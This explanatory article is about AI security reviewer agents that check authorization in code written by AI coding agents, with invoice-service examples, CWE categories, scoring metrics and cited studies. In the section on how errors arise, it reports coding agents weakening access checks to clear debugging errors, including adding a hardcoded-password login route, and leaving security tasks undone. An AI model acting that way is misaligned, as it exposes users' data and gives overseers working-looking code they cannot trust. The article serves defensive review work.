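# AI security reviewers that check authorization in code written by other AI agents

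## Authorization, privilege boundaries and the two agents

Authorization is the part of a program that decides whether a caller may perform an operation on an object. For example, it prevents one bank customer from reading another's statements and a trainee from deleting the company's accounts. Programmers used to write nearly all of this logic by hand. Now much of it is written by AI coding agents, which are language models with access to files, a terminal and other tools. Some teams have a separate AI agent review the code for missing or incorrect authorization checks.

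The author agent writes the code. It receives a task, such as adding a page where customers can download their invoices, and edits files until the feature works. The reviewer agent checks that code and reports security errors, ideally with the request an attacker would send and the lines that would let it through. It may also issue a clearance, a statement that an access is properly protected. Both agents may run on the same underlying model and differ only in their instructions and tools.

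A reviewer agent can read each change, a short list of added and removed lines, before developers merge it into the main version of a program, or it can audit the whole repository where the code is kept. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer built for audits, which maintainers run on their own source code and can run again after later changes. Review before merging takes less work and stops an error earlier, but the changed lines often don't show whether authorization is correct. A new function may be safe because of a check in a file that the change never touched, and a one-line edit to a shared helper can expose fifty functions that appear nowhere in the change.

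### An invoice service with one check missing

Take a billing service whose customers are companies, all sharing one database. Software of this kind is "multi-tenant", and each company is a tenant. A bakery and a law firm are both tenants. Each has an account, every user belongs to one account, and so does every invoice. To fetch an invoice, the user's browser sends a request to the route `GET /api/invoices/{id}`, with the invoice number in place of `{id}`. A route is the usual kind of entry point in a web backend, meaning a place where an outside request enters the program. The function behind it, the handler, might look like this in Python (the example follows one by Duarte and colleagues):

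```python
@app.get("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id).first_or_404()
    return invoice.to_dict()
```

The line `@login_required` performs authentication: it establishes who the caller is and turns away anyone without a valid login. Authorization is the further decision about what that caller may do, and the handler never makes it. The query selects an invoice by number alone. A bakery employee who opens her company's invoice 1041 and then changes the number in the request to 1042 receives the law firm's invoice. Her login was genuine and the authentication check did its job. (Programmers shorten both words to "auth", a habit that the maintainers of the main catalogue of software weaknesses discourage for exactly this reason.)

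One more condition in the query repairs the handler:

```python
@app.get("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id,
        Invoice.account_id == current_user.account_id).first_or_404()
    return invoice.to_dict()
```

Now the database returns a row only if the invoice belongs to the caller's own account. Otherwise `first_or_404` ends the request with "not found".

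The security vendor Sweet Security describes the same flaw, also in a billing portal, in Help Net Security's *The attacks that worked in 2026 didn't break anything* (2026). Between January and September 2026, its researchers attacked the live systems of 41 US enterprises with their permission and proved 230 attack paths from start to finish. Access across tenants was the most common type, at 39 paths. Injection, in which an attacker slips commands into an input field, made up 7%. The article puts access-control failures at 43%, but that figure includes 38 authentication bypasses, and without them the share is closer to a quarter. These are a vendor's figures about its own customers, and they may not carry over to other companies. When an attacker uses the flaw, the request is well formed, the login is valid, and the logs record a success, so monitoring has little to detect. Finding the flaw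 therefore requires reading the code or testing the running service with two accounts.

### Authorization as a relation, and what a sound check must do

Duarte and colleagues write an application's policy as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when user u may act on resource r. For reading invoices in the billing service it is short:

permitted(u, r) holds exactly when account(u) = account(r).

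Permission also depends on the operation. If every employee of the bakery may read its invoices but only the manager may delete them, permitted(u, r) needs one definition for reading and a narrower one for deleting. The code need not state either rule explicitly. The developers may have the rules in their heads or in a design document, or they may not decide on them until a customer complains.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines what it takes to enforce a given policy, for use in FLINT, its tool for verifying access checks. An access check is a statement meant to stop a caller who lacks permission. Every path through the handler must include, before the access takes effect, a check that applies to the authenticated caller, concerns the object being accessed, ends the request when it fails, and is strong enough for the operation. The table gives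 a violation of each condition. In every row, the handler has already fetched the invoice by number alone. `abort(403)` ends the request with a refusal, and the helper `can_read` returns true when a user may read an object.

| Condition | A line that violates it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for the authenticated caller | `if invoice.account_id != int(request.args["account_id"]): abort(403)` | The account number comes from the request, so the caller can simply type in the law firm's |
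| Concerns the accessed object | `if not can_read(current_user, current_user.account): abort(403)` | The check is about the caller's own account, and every caller passes it |
| Ends the request on failure | `if invoice.account_id != current_user.account_id: log.warning("wrong account")` | The handler writes a log entry and then returns the invoice anyway |
| Is strong enough for the operation | `if not can_read(current_user, invoice): abort(403)`, in the handler that deletes invoices | Anyone at the bakery who may read an invoice can delete it |

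All four lines look like access checks, and a hurried reader, human or otherwise, could take any of them for one.

For the last condition, Yang and colleagues rate authority as none (0), read (1), write (2) or full (3). Reading requires at least 1, while writing, deleting and creating require at least 2. They treat a deletion as taking effect when the delete statement runs, but a read only when the data leaves the handler. A handler can therefore safely fetch the law firm's invoice, compare the accounts and refuse to return it if they don't match, but comparing them after deleting the invoice is too late to protect it. The condition must also hold "on every path", so a check that the handler skips whenever the request contains `preview=true` doesn't satisfy it, because the caller writes the request.

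Some violations are harder to spot. A request may cover a batch of invoices while the handler checks access to only one. A handler that creates invoices may also copy the owner's account number from the request, which lets a bakery employee create an invoice in the law firm's account.

Sound authorization checks also vary in form. The corrected handler builds the restriction into its query. Another application might load the invoice and compare owners in an `if` statement, call a permission function, or admit only users with a certain role. Where invoices belong to projects, the handler might check the user's access to the project instead. The check may also be outside the handler, in an annotation above it or in middleware, which is code that the framework runs before the handler and that developers often register in a different file. A reviewer that looks only at the body of `get_invoice`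 will therefore raise false alarms when the check is elsewhere.

### Object-level and function-level failures

The missing ownership check is an object-level failure, because the caller may use the function but not on this object. The security company Palo Alto Networks similarly describes such failures as checks that cover the function but not the object. The billing service could also fail at the function level. Suppose that `POST /api/admin/credit-notes`, a route for the billing company's own staff, requires a login but never checks that the caller works there. Any bakery employee could then issue a credit note. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Broken Function Level Authorization?* describes the general pattern as ordinary users reaching administrative functions. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks object-level failure first and function-level failure fifth in its 2023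 list of risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests.

The two routes need different repairs. A role check closes the credit-note route but would not close the invoice route, because the bakery employee and the law firm's employee hold the same role.

Researchers label these failures with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software error types that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. *CWE-862*, "Missing Authorization", covers a program that performs no authorization check. *CWE-863*, "Incorrect Authorization", covers a program that performs the check incorrectly; the catalogue's example is a medical records page that reads the caller's role from a cookie, which any caller can set to "Reader". *CWE-639*, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", covers a program that lets a caller reach another user's record by changing the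 value that identifies it. The invoice service has this flaw, and the catalogue's example is also an invoice query.

The labels overlap more than their definitions suggest. MITRE files CWE-639 under CWE-863 (incorrect authorization), although the flawed invoice handler has no ownership check at all. One of the examples for CWE-862 (missing authorization) is a message board where any logged-in user can read any private message by supplying its number, which is the same flaw as in the invoice handler. A benchmark that required the exact CWE number would penalise a reviewer agent for missing a distinction that is unclear in MITRE's own examples.

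Practitioners have other names for this flaw, mainly insecure direct object reference (IDOR) and broken object-level authorization (BOLA). Many writers treat the two as synonyms, but MITRE suspects that IDOR is a part of BOLA and says the relationship needs more research. "Broken access control" is the general term for any failure to enforce authorization, whether the check is missing or wrong.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier. Incorrect authorization ranks 17th and CWE-639 ranks 24th, up from 30th, while SQL injection ranks second. The list also gives the number of entries each weakness has in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Missing authorization and CWE-639 have none, but this is not reassuring, because the catalogue covers flaws with a public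 identifier, mostly in products that many organisations install. An ownership check missing from one company's billing portal will rarely get an identifier.

### Privilege boundaries outside web routes

A privilege boundary is a line between what one user, role, tenant or process may do and what another may do. The invoice route crosses the line between two tenants. An author agent that builds the rest of the service will draw several more lines, in files that don't look like web code:

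- A database can enforce row policies, rules attached to a table that hide rows from some callers. With a policy that limits each session to its own account, even the flawed handler would be safe, unless the service connects as a database user who is exempt from the policy.
- Cloud providers assign roles to running programs. If the program that turns invoices into PDF files holds a role that can read all of the company's storage, an error in that program exposes all of it.
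- Build systems, which test and publish each new version of the code, hold tokens. A job that only runs tests has no need for a token that can change the repository.
- AI assistants call tools. If the billing service offers a support assistant with a tool `get_invoice(id)`, and the tool runs with the service's own database access, then the tool has to check permission for the person who is chatting, because the database won't.

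Privilege boundaries also exist between the parts of a single system. Sweet Security's researchers often found a gateway that authenticated requests in front of services that trusted every request they received. They bypassed authentication by finding another URL for the same function, or by adding a header that the service trusted because only the gateway was supposed to set it.

Research on authorization flaws also covers software outside the web. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) cites work on missing permission checks in the Linux kernel and distributed cloud systems, and on excessive role permissions in applications for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. MITRE has recorded cases including a deployment tool that let users create or update applications without the required privileges, an operating-system kernel that skipped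 a privilege check before changing file permissions, and a platform for building language-model applications that let non-administrators switch apps on and off. But most studies of AI reviewers use web backends, and it isn't clear whether a reviewer that does well on web routes would do as well on cloud roles.

### Why one rule catches SQL injection and misses the invoice flaw

Suppose that the billing service also has a search box, behind the same login check:

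```python
q = request.args["q"]
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE memo LIKE '%{q}%'")
```

The second line pastes the caller's text straight into a database command. A caller who types a quotation mark followed by their own commands can change what the database does. This is SQL injection, and the standard fix is to send the text separately, as a parameter that the database never runs as a command.

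A static analyser, a program that searches source code for errors by fixed rules without running it, can find this reliably enough to be useful. Its developers list the functions that read from a request and the operations that must never receive such data raw, and the analyser checks whether data flows from those functions to those operations. The list is written once for a language and its common libraries, and it works for a billing service, a game or a hospital system, because a caller should not be able to rewrite a database command in any of them.

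No such list covers the invoice handler. As Duarte and colleagues point out, the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. It is an error in this business because each invoice belongs to one account, and only that account may read it. The query in MITRE's invoice example for CWE-639 is safe from injection because it passes the invoice number as a proper parameter, but it still returns any invoice to anyone who requests it.

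An analyser could report every lookup that uses a number from the request, but most of those reports would be false alarms, because a lookup is wrong only if nothing else in the application has already restricted the caller. According to Duarte and colleagues, the authorization rules in CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used analysers, test whether a framework's standard guard is present. The rules can't test whether it is the right guard for the object, because that depends on the policy, which they don't contain.

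MITRE rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis as "limited" against CWE-862 and CWE-863, saying that such tools struggle with custom authorization schemes, but as "high" against CWE-639. The lower rating seems the better guide, because MITRE supports the higher one only with a general description of tracing data from input to a dangerous operation, and claims only that the tools find some instances of the weakness.

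Some program analyses built for authorization work without a language model. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* describes several. AutoISES infers security rules from the code and looks for violations, MACE checks that database operations enforce authorization consistently, and BolaRay tests an application against four common models of who may access what. Rules are therefore useful here, but a rule written in advance can't supply the policy of the application under review. Each tool has to get that policy from the developers, from how the rest of the code behaves, or from an assumption about what applications usually do. A reviewer agent infers it by reading the code. If the invoice table has an `account_id` column and the neighbouring handlers filter by it, the agent concludes that this handler should filter too. This is often a good guess at the intended policy,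 but it can be wrong.

### Recall, precision and paired detection

Suppose testers collect ten known authorization errors from ten applications, keep the code from before and after each fix, and run a reviewer agent on all twenty versions. On the vulnerable versions, the agent makes 24 reports. Seven identify known errors. People check the other 17 and find five real errors that nobody had recorded and twelve false alarms. On the fixed versions, the agent still reports two of the seven known errors it had found.

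| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the known errors that the reviewer reports | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Precision | Share of the reviewer's reports that are real errors | 12 of 24, or 50% |
| Paired detection | Share of the known errors that the reviewer reports in the vulnerable version and not in the fixed one | 5 of 10, or 50% |

A reviewer could easily inflate its recall by flagging every handler with an identifier in its route. It would find the invoice flaw and probably most of the other nine, but it would also flag the corrected invoice handler, and its paired detection would be close to zero. Duarte and colleagues use paired scoring so that indiscriminate flagging doesn't count as success. Each fix removes only one error, so they ignore reports about anything else in the fixed version.

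Whatever the scoring rule, recall also can't be measured against every error in a real application, because nobody has a full list of them. A recall of 70% means 70% of the errors that somebody had already found and written down, and these may well be the easier ones. There is no such list for precision, so somebody has to judge each report individually. Precision also affects how much of a maintainer's time the reviewer takes. At 50% precision, a maintainer reads two reports for every real error.

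## Authorization errors in code written by AI agents

Authorization errors are common in applications that AI agents write. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or Lovable, a platform that turns plain-language descriptions into web applications. In each application, the agent had written at least 90% of the commits (saved changes) and 90% of the lines. The researchers audited a random sample of 200 from the 984 that were web applications with a working public site, and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities (29%), and it affected 64% of the audited applications. About four in five of the 339 were of critical or high severity, and 261 were in backend code.

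To find the errors, Deng and colleagues had two coding agents audit every application, each with two sets of security instructions. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced each one through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the team then checked these by hand and kept only the ones they both judged exploitable, so false alarms probably don't account for much of the total. Missed errors are harder to rule out, because AI agents did the searching. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the agents' reports and found nothing new, but with a sample that small, the agents could still be missing up to 15%.

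### How the errors get into the code

Deng and colleagues also read each vulnerability's commit history to see how it arose. Their counts cover all 1,186 vulnerabilities, not just authorization errors, so they are only a rough guide to what causes those errors.

In 110 cases the agent had applied a protection in one place and not in others. One agent wrote a function that checks the caller's key and attached it to a new group of routes, but left 11 older handlers without it. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines would see the correct new check but not the 11 unprotected handlers. Agents sometimes do the reverse and add a route that bypasses a protection the rest of the application enforces.

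Another 100 vulnerabilities, mostly broken access control, were introduced during debugging, when an agent removed an error such as a failed login or a blocked request by weakening the check that caused it. One agent got around a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password in the code. In 50 more cases, the agent left a security task for later and never returned to it. One sign-in route had a note to add password verification, but it logged in anyone who supplied a registered email address.

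The largest group, 752 vulnerabilities or 63%, came from what the researchers call knowledge defects, meaning that the user or the agent didn't recognise what security the application needed. A text search can't find a rule that nobody wrote down, though it can find a leftover note about password verification.

### A token for anyone with the identifier

The security company Sygnia reported a flaw of this last kind in July 2026, after a penetration test (an attack authorised by the system's owner). The client was a financial institution with US$2 billion in client assets, according to *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data* (Tarre, 2026). The institution had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write much of an application for signing up new customers. Applicants could leave halfway and return before they had an account or password, so Claude wrote the backend to recognise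 them by a temporary access token.

The design described in The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* included security controls such as token expiry, rate limiting, audit logs, session restoration and detection of suspicious activity, but it did not specify what a person must prove before the backend gives them a token. The backend issued one to anyone who sent an applicant's GUID, a globally unique identifier for the applicant's record. A person with another applicant's GUID could access that applicant's name, contact details, financial and payment information, identity-verification data and Social Security number. The same token also gave access to the records of co-applicants, whose details someone else may have entered.

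This is the same flaw as in the invoice example, but with a longer identifier. GUIDs are usually too long to guess, so the attack is harder because the attacker must first obtain one, perhaps from a forwarded link or a log file. But programmers don't normally treat identifiers as secrets, and applications tend to expose them in many places.

A reviewer with a checklist of security features could have passed this application, since most of the features were there. Sygnia's testers found the flaw by using a language model to look for problems with trust boundaries and business logic in parts of the code. So a model can find this kind of error in code written by a model, but one success doesn't show how often a reviewer would share the author's mistaken assumption. Sygnia didn't name the client, and it launched a set of AI security services on the same day. Nobody outside the company has confirmed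 the details.

### What agents do when the prompt states the rule

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, a study for the research group Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a multi-user service where users create jobs, upload files to them and search them. Each agent built it three times in FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times in Next.js, a JavaScript framework, for a total of 12 sessions. Six prompts in a fixed order added login, uploads, search, administration, sharing and production settings. The researchers then ran 33 scripted exploit tests with fixed pass conditions, 25 covering requirements in the prompts and eight covering unrequested protections.

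The prompts specified that users should see only their own jobs, that only a job's owner should be able to download or share its files, and that every administrator route should refuse ordinary users. The test suite created one administrator and one ordinary user, each with a job.

On FastAPI, Claude Code passed 24 of the 25 requirement tests in every session and Codex passed 23. Ong and Vikati attribute the failures to password hashing and a missing limit on page size. Those two problems account for every lost point, so all six FastAPI versions must have passed any access tests among the 25, although Ong and Vikati give no separate score for access between users. The Next.js results varied much more, from 56% to 92%, and administrator access control worked in some runs and failed in others. All six Next.js versions also failed the study's check of basic function, so some of these failures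 may come from features that didn't work at all.

The study therefore suggests that current agents can usually implement an ownership rule when the prompt states it and the framework helps. It doesn't show what they do when the prompt omits the rule. In the tests for eight unrequested protections, no session added rate limiting or the standard security headers, and only three rejected weak passwords. Agents that add so little beyond the prompt may well leave out an ownership rule that the user took for granted, but none of the examples Ong and Vikati give for these tests concerns authorization.

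They also ran static analysers on all 12 versions: Bandit, Semgrep with four sets of rules, and two tools that look for dependencies with known flaws. None reported anything, even on the Next.js versions where administrator access control had failed.

### Code that runs and still exposes other users' data

A program that starts and handles requests may still return one user's data to another. *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku (Khan, 2026), compared whether generated backends ran with whether they kept users' data separate. Khan gave three models five tasks, with five attempts at each, which produced 75 FastAPI backends. All 25 from DeepSeek V3.2 started without changes, as did 24 of 25 from GPT-5.2 and 22 of 25 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

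Khan then attacked 30 of the backends by hand, the three best and three worst for each task according to an earlier vulnerability score. He confirmed at least one flaw in 22 of them. DeepSeek's code had 21 flaws, GPT-5.2's had 13 and Gemini's had 11. Thirteen of DeepSeek's flaws exposed confidential data, and broken object-level authorization appeared repeatedly among them.

Khan's suggestion that tidy, working code makes reviewers less suspicious is plausible, but he didn't test it on reviewers. Three models are too few to establish that better builds go with worse security, and GPT-5.2 had one more failed build than DeepSeek but eight fewer flaws. DeepSeek also wrote longer programs, with nearly twice as many endpoints as Gemini's, and each endpoint is another place where a check can be left out. Because Khan picked extreme cases for the manual tests, 22 out of 30 is not an estimate of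 how often such code is flawed. Still, a successful build is very little evidence that a program's authorization is correct.

Some of the worst errors were in the code that creates users. Carried over to the billing service, DeepSeek's version would look roughly like this:

```python
class UserBase(BaseModel):
    email: str
    role: str

class UserCreate(UserBase):
    password: str

@app.post("/api/users")
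def create_user(new: UserCreate):
    db.add(User(email=new.email, role=new.role,
                password_hash=hash_password(new.password)))
    db.commit()
```

`UserCreate` lists the fields that a caller may send. The class itself declares only the password, but it also inherits `role` from `UserBase`, and the handler copies that value into the database. Anyone who registers with the role "admin" becomes an administrator. This error is called mass assignment, which means the server accepts fields from the request that it should set itself. GPT-5.2 made the same error in two of its five backends for role-based access, where it put `role` directly in the public class.

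The request passes validation because `role` is a legitimate field with a legitimate value. Bandit and Semgrep gave no warning. Khan also tested the running backends with an automated scanner, which reported no access-control errors but never logged in to the role-based backends. According to Khan, these let only administrators create accounts, so the scanner could not get one. That restriction would also make the exposed role field mostly harmless, which seems to conflict with the finding. However, the DeepSeek handler printed in the thesis has no such restriction.

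### Missing row policies in Lovable applications

So far, a backend has stood between the user and the database. Many Lovable applications work differently, as Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, explains. The browser sends its requests straight to the database with a key that every visitor can see. The database's row policies then have to do all the authorization. For the billing service, a sound policy for reading might be:

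```sql
CREATE POLICY read_invoices ON invoices
FOR SELECT USING (account_id = current_account_id());
```

Here `current_account_id()` stands for a function that returns the caller's account. If the author agent writes `USING (true)` instead, the policy exists but lets every caller read every invoice. If the agent never turns on row policies for the table, the database may return the same rows. In both cases the application's own pages would look normal because they request only the current user's invoices, but an attacker could change the request to ask for all of them.

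Palmer found tables without adequate policies in March 2025, notified Lovable the next day and published the flaw in May. His *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reports that 170 of the 1,645 Lovable projects scanned, about 10%, exposed data. The affected tables contained email addresses, payment records and keys for other services. In some projects an outsider could also write to the database, for example to change a customer's payment status.

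INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It also records that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Many of those customers have never written a row policy, so in practice either the agent writes the policies or no one does. Lovable's publishing step warns about tables without row policies, but Palmer points out that it doesn't necessarily tell the user whether a policy is strict enough.

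A reviewer agent that reads only the browser code can't find this flaw. It also needs the database policies, which may be missing from the repository if somebody set them up in the database provider's control panel.

### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks of generated code test many programs under the same conditions, but they provide less information about authorization than their headline results suggest. For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) wrote specifications for 28 small backends and had 11 models implement each one in 14 frameworks, 392 tasks in all. OpenAI's o1 produced working code most often, in 60% of tasks, and o3-mini most often produced code that was both working and secure, in 35%. Exploits written by security experts succeeded against about half of the working programs.

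Most of these models came out in 2024, and all of them are well behind current ones. Improper access control is one of 13 weakness types in the benchmark, and the main scores combine it with SQL injection, weak error handling and others, so the exploit rate doesn't measure how often authorization errors occur. The backends have only about two endpoints on average, so a model has few chances to protect one handler and leave another unprotected.

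One BaxBench experiment bears on authorization because it varied how much security guidance the prompt contained. A general reminder to follow good security practice considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models. A prompt that listed the specific vulnerabilities to avoid produced the highest share of secure programs for every model tested, though usually with fewer working programs. Real users can rarely write such a list, since they would have to know the errors in advance.

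*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing projects. More than 70% of the working solutions contained exploitable vulnerabilities. This figure, too, covers security errors in general. Among these studies, only the audit by Deng and colleagues gives a clear share for broken access control, the 29% cited at the start of this section.

### Four types of error

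*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* separates horizontal violations, where a caller reaches the data of another user at the same level, from vertical ones, where a caller gains the powers of a higher role. It also separates unauthorised reads from unauthorised writes. These categories describe what the attacker gains. For a reviewer it is also useful to sort errors by what is wrong in the code:

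| Type | In the billing service | Case in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Any logged-in customer can issue a credit note | The 11 unprotected handlers in the audit by Deng and colleagues; Palmer's tables without row policies |
| Check on the wrong object | The handler checks the invoice and then returns a file that belongs to a different one | Sygnia's case is the closest: the backend relied on the record's identifier and never verified the requester |
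| Read protected, write unprotected | Viewing an invoice requires the right account, but changing it requires only the invoice number | No clear case; some of Palmer's projects allowed both reads and writes |
| Owner or role supplied by the client | The handler takes the account number for a new invoice from the request | The `role` field in Khan's backends |

None of these studies counts errors by these four types. Yang and colleagues did count flaw types with FLINT, but in existing open-source applications.

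The second type is probably the easiest to overlook, because the check can be perfectly correct for the object that it covers. Suppose that invoices have attached files:

```python
@app.get("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/files/<int:file_id>")
@login_required
def get_file(invoice_id, file_id):
    Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id,
        Invoice.account_id == current_user.account_id).first_or_404()
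    return File.query.get_or_404(file_id).to_dict()
```

The invoice query is the same correct query used in the corrected handler, but the last line fetches the file by its own number without checking that it belongs to that invoice. A bakery employee can therefore fetch the law firm's file by putting her own invoice's number in the first position and the file's number in the second. Adding `File.invoice_id == invoice_id` to the second query fixes the handler.

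To catch the third type of error, a reviewer has to compare handlers. A `PATCH` handler that loads an invoice by number may look like a design choice until the reviewer sees that the `GET` handler for the same invoice filters by account. To catch the fourth type, the reviewer needs a list of the fields that only the server should set, including inherited ones.

### Whether agents do worse than human programmers

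None of these studies fairly compares human programmers with AI agents, which would require giving both the same specification and running the same exploits against their code. Deng and colleagues report OWASP's figure for broken access control, 3.74% of applications, beside their own 64%, but they warn against a direct comparison because the two datasets differ in scope and in how people looked for errors. SusVibes uses tasks where human programmers had already written vulnerable code, so the human failure rate is 100% by design and the benchmark can't be used to tell who would do better on ordinary work. Vero and colleagues used human-written programs to refine their exploits, but they report scores only for models.

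According to a widely repeated statistic, AI coding assistants increase "privilege escalation paths" by 322%. The figure comes from *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (Nussbaum, 2025), a blog post about code from very large companies by a product manager at the security company Apiiro. The post doesn't define a privilege escalation path, give any counts, or state what the increase is relative to. IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos but creating timebombs* (2025) presents it as a comparison with code written without AI, but Nussbaum doesn't say that. Elsewhere the post compares June 2025 with December 2024, so the 322% could instead be a change over time.

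The amount of code matters even more. An increase of 322% means about 4.2 times as many paths, and Nussbaum also reports that developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits. If the 322% compares raw totals, most of the increase could come from more code, with little change in the error rate. Because the post doesn't give the definitions and counts, the statistic can't support a claim that AI agents write worse authorization code than people do. The post ends by advertising Apiiro's own AI security agent.

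## Giving the reviewer the intended policy and a complete list of entry points

The people running a review need a written policy, meaning what each caller may do, and a written list of every entry point. They can then see whether the reviewer agent gave an answer for each entry point under that policy. Without both, they can't tell why the reviewer reported nothing about the billing service, for example. It may have checked everything, opened a few files and stopped, or read the flawed invoice handler and assumed that invoices are shared documents. The list can be long, since the applications in the benchmark by Duarte and colleagues have a median of 220 routes, and the largest has 999.

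### Where the policy comes from

The best source for the intended policy is an access matrix, a table of who may do what, approved by someone responsible for the product. Few teams seem to have one. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) says that the overwhelming majority of web applications came without a specification of their authorization policy. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that such specifications may not exist for modern Java web applications either. A team that has a matrix can easily give it to a reviewer. For teams that host their code on GitLab, *Customize review instructions for the Agent Platform* explains how to refer GitLab's general review agent to a file such as `docs/security-checklist.md`, which the agent reads before the review.

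Documentation and tests are also evidence of intent. A help page may state that managers can delete invoices. A test that logs in as a bakery employee, requests the law firm's invoice and checks for a "not found" response is more precise, because it specifies the caller, the object and the outcome. But author agents also write documentation and tests, and a test written to match finished code records what the code does, including its mistakes.

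The original request to the author agent may be the only statement of the policy that a person wrote. The prompts in Ong and Vikati's experiment specified that users should see only their own jobs, so a reviewer with those prompts could check the code against that rule. Ordinary requests are vaguer. In "add a page where customers can download their invoices", the policy is stated only by the word "their". It suggests that the bakery shouldn't get the law firm's invoices, but it doesn't settle whether every bakery employee should get the bakery's invoices. Even a long design can omit the important rule, as Sygnia found with the onboarding application that issued a token to anyone with an applicant's identifier.

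The remaining source of the intended policy is the code itself, which is always available but is also what the reviewer is checking. GitLab (2026) lists the authorization model as context that code doesn't contain, although a column such as `account_id` is indirect evidence of it. Another approach is to assume that the application follows common practice. Near and Jackson, in *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications*, compare the data that an application exposes with a catalogue of common access-control patterns, and the user only has to match the application's data types to those in the catalogue.

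These sources can conflict. If the help page reserves deletion for managers but the code allows it for everyone, the reviewer should report the conflict and leave the decision to a person. It should also record the source of each rule it applies, so that a maintainer can see which findings are based on guesses.

### A matrix for the invoice service

The billing service has three rules so far: every employee may read their own company's invoices, only a manager may delete them, and only the billing company's staff may issue credit notes. This matrix fills in the rest with plausible choices:

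| Caller | Account that owns the invoice | Read | Create | Change | Delete | Issue credit note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Their own | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Employee | Another | No | No | No | No | No |
| Manager | Their own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager | Another | No | No | No | No | No |
| Billing company's staff | Any | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Visitor without a login | Any | No | No | No | No | No |

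Each of the 21 cells marked "No" describes a request that the service must refuse, and so gives the reviewer something to check:

- For each entry point that returns invoice data, which line stops a bakery employee from receiving the law firm's invoice?
- In each handler that deletes invoices, which line lets a manager through and refuses other employees?
- When a caller creates an invoice, where does its account number come from, and can the caller influence it?
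- Which line establishes that a person issuing a credit note works for the billing company?
- Staff can read every account's invoices. What stops them from changing or deleting one?

The reviewer should answer each question by citing a file and line, or by giving a request that gets past the authorization check. A general statement such as "The application uses role-based access control" doesn't answer any of them.

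The number of checks grows with the number of entry points. Suppose five of them return invoice data: the invoice route, the search box, the attached files, a PDF download and the support assistant's tool. The "Read" column has three refusals (an employee of another account, a manager of another account, and a visitor), so the reviewer has 15 combinations to rule out. One shared check may cover several of them, but the reviewer still has to confirm that each entry point uses it. The reviewer should also check the "Yes" cells, because a repair that locks managers out of their own invoices is an error too.

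This simple table leaves some things out. An employee is allowed to change an invoice, but if the handler accepts a new `account_id`, she can move the invoice into the law firm's account. The "Change" column should therefore list the permitted fields. Some objects have no owner. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a flaw in the online-shop software WooCommerce that let signed-in customers view all guest orders, with names, addresses and phone numbers. Guest orders come from buyers without accounts, so a table that distinguishes only between "their own" and "another" has no obvious row for them. When the policy doesn't cover a case, the reviewer should ask.

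### Finding every entry point

Many web frameworks can print their registered routes, which is a good start for the list. The rule-based tool route-detect, described by the security company Red Canary, can add detail by finding routes in source code and sorting them by whether they have authentication and authorization. A route with a login check but no visible authorization deserves an early look. It isn't necessarily wrong, since the restriction may be inside a database query, as in the corrected invoice handler.

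Some entry points don't look like routes. Son and colleagues explain that in PHP, a visitor can run any file of the application by putting its name in the URL, so every file is a possible entry point. They found two files in an application called DNscript that had no security checks and let anyone who requested them alter the database. Entry points also depend on how a program is deployed. GitHub found that anyone could sign in to the chat application Rocket.Chat with any password, but only through a service that the program exposes when it runs as several separate services. This was an authentication flaw, but a reviewer checking authorization could also have missed that entry point if its list was based on the standard deployment.

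An omission from the list is serious because every later step of the review depends on it. For example, ABSENTIA's map of routes lacked the vulnerable route in 3 of its 30 test cases. An easy precaution is to compare the agent's list with the routes the framework prints and the addresses in the server's logs, and to explain every difference.

### Inferring a missing check from similar code

Without a written policy, a reviewer can compare similar pieces of code. If nine handlers that change invoices check the caller's account and the tenth doesn't, the tenth is probably wrong. RoleCast, built by Son and colleagues in 2011, applies this idea to database writes. It traces the chains of calls that lead to each write and collects the conditions that decide whether the write happens. It keeps the conditions where one outcome ends the program quickly, as a refusal does. Then it groups the code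 by user role, on the assumption that programmers keep administrators' pages and customers' pages in different files. Within a group, it treats a variable as part of the security logic if at least half of the call chains check it, and reports the chains that don't.

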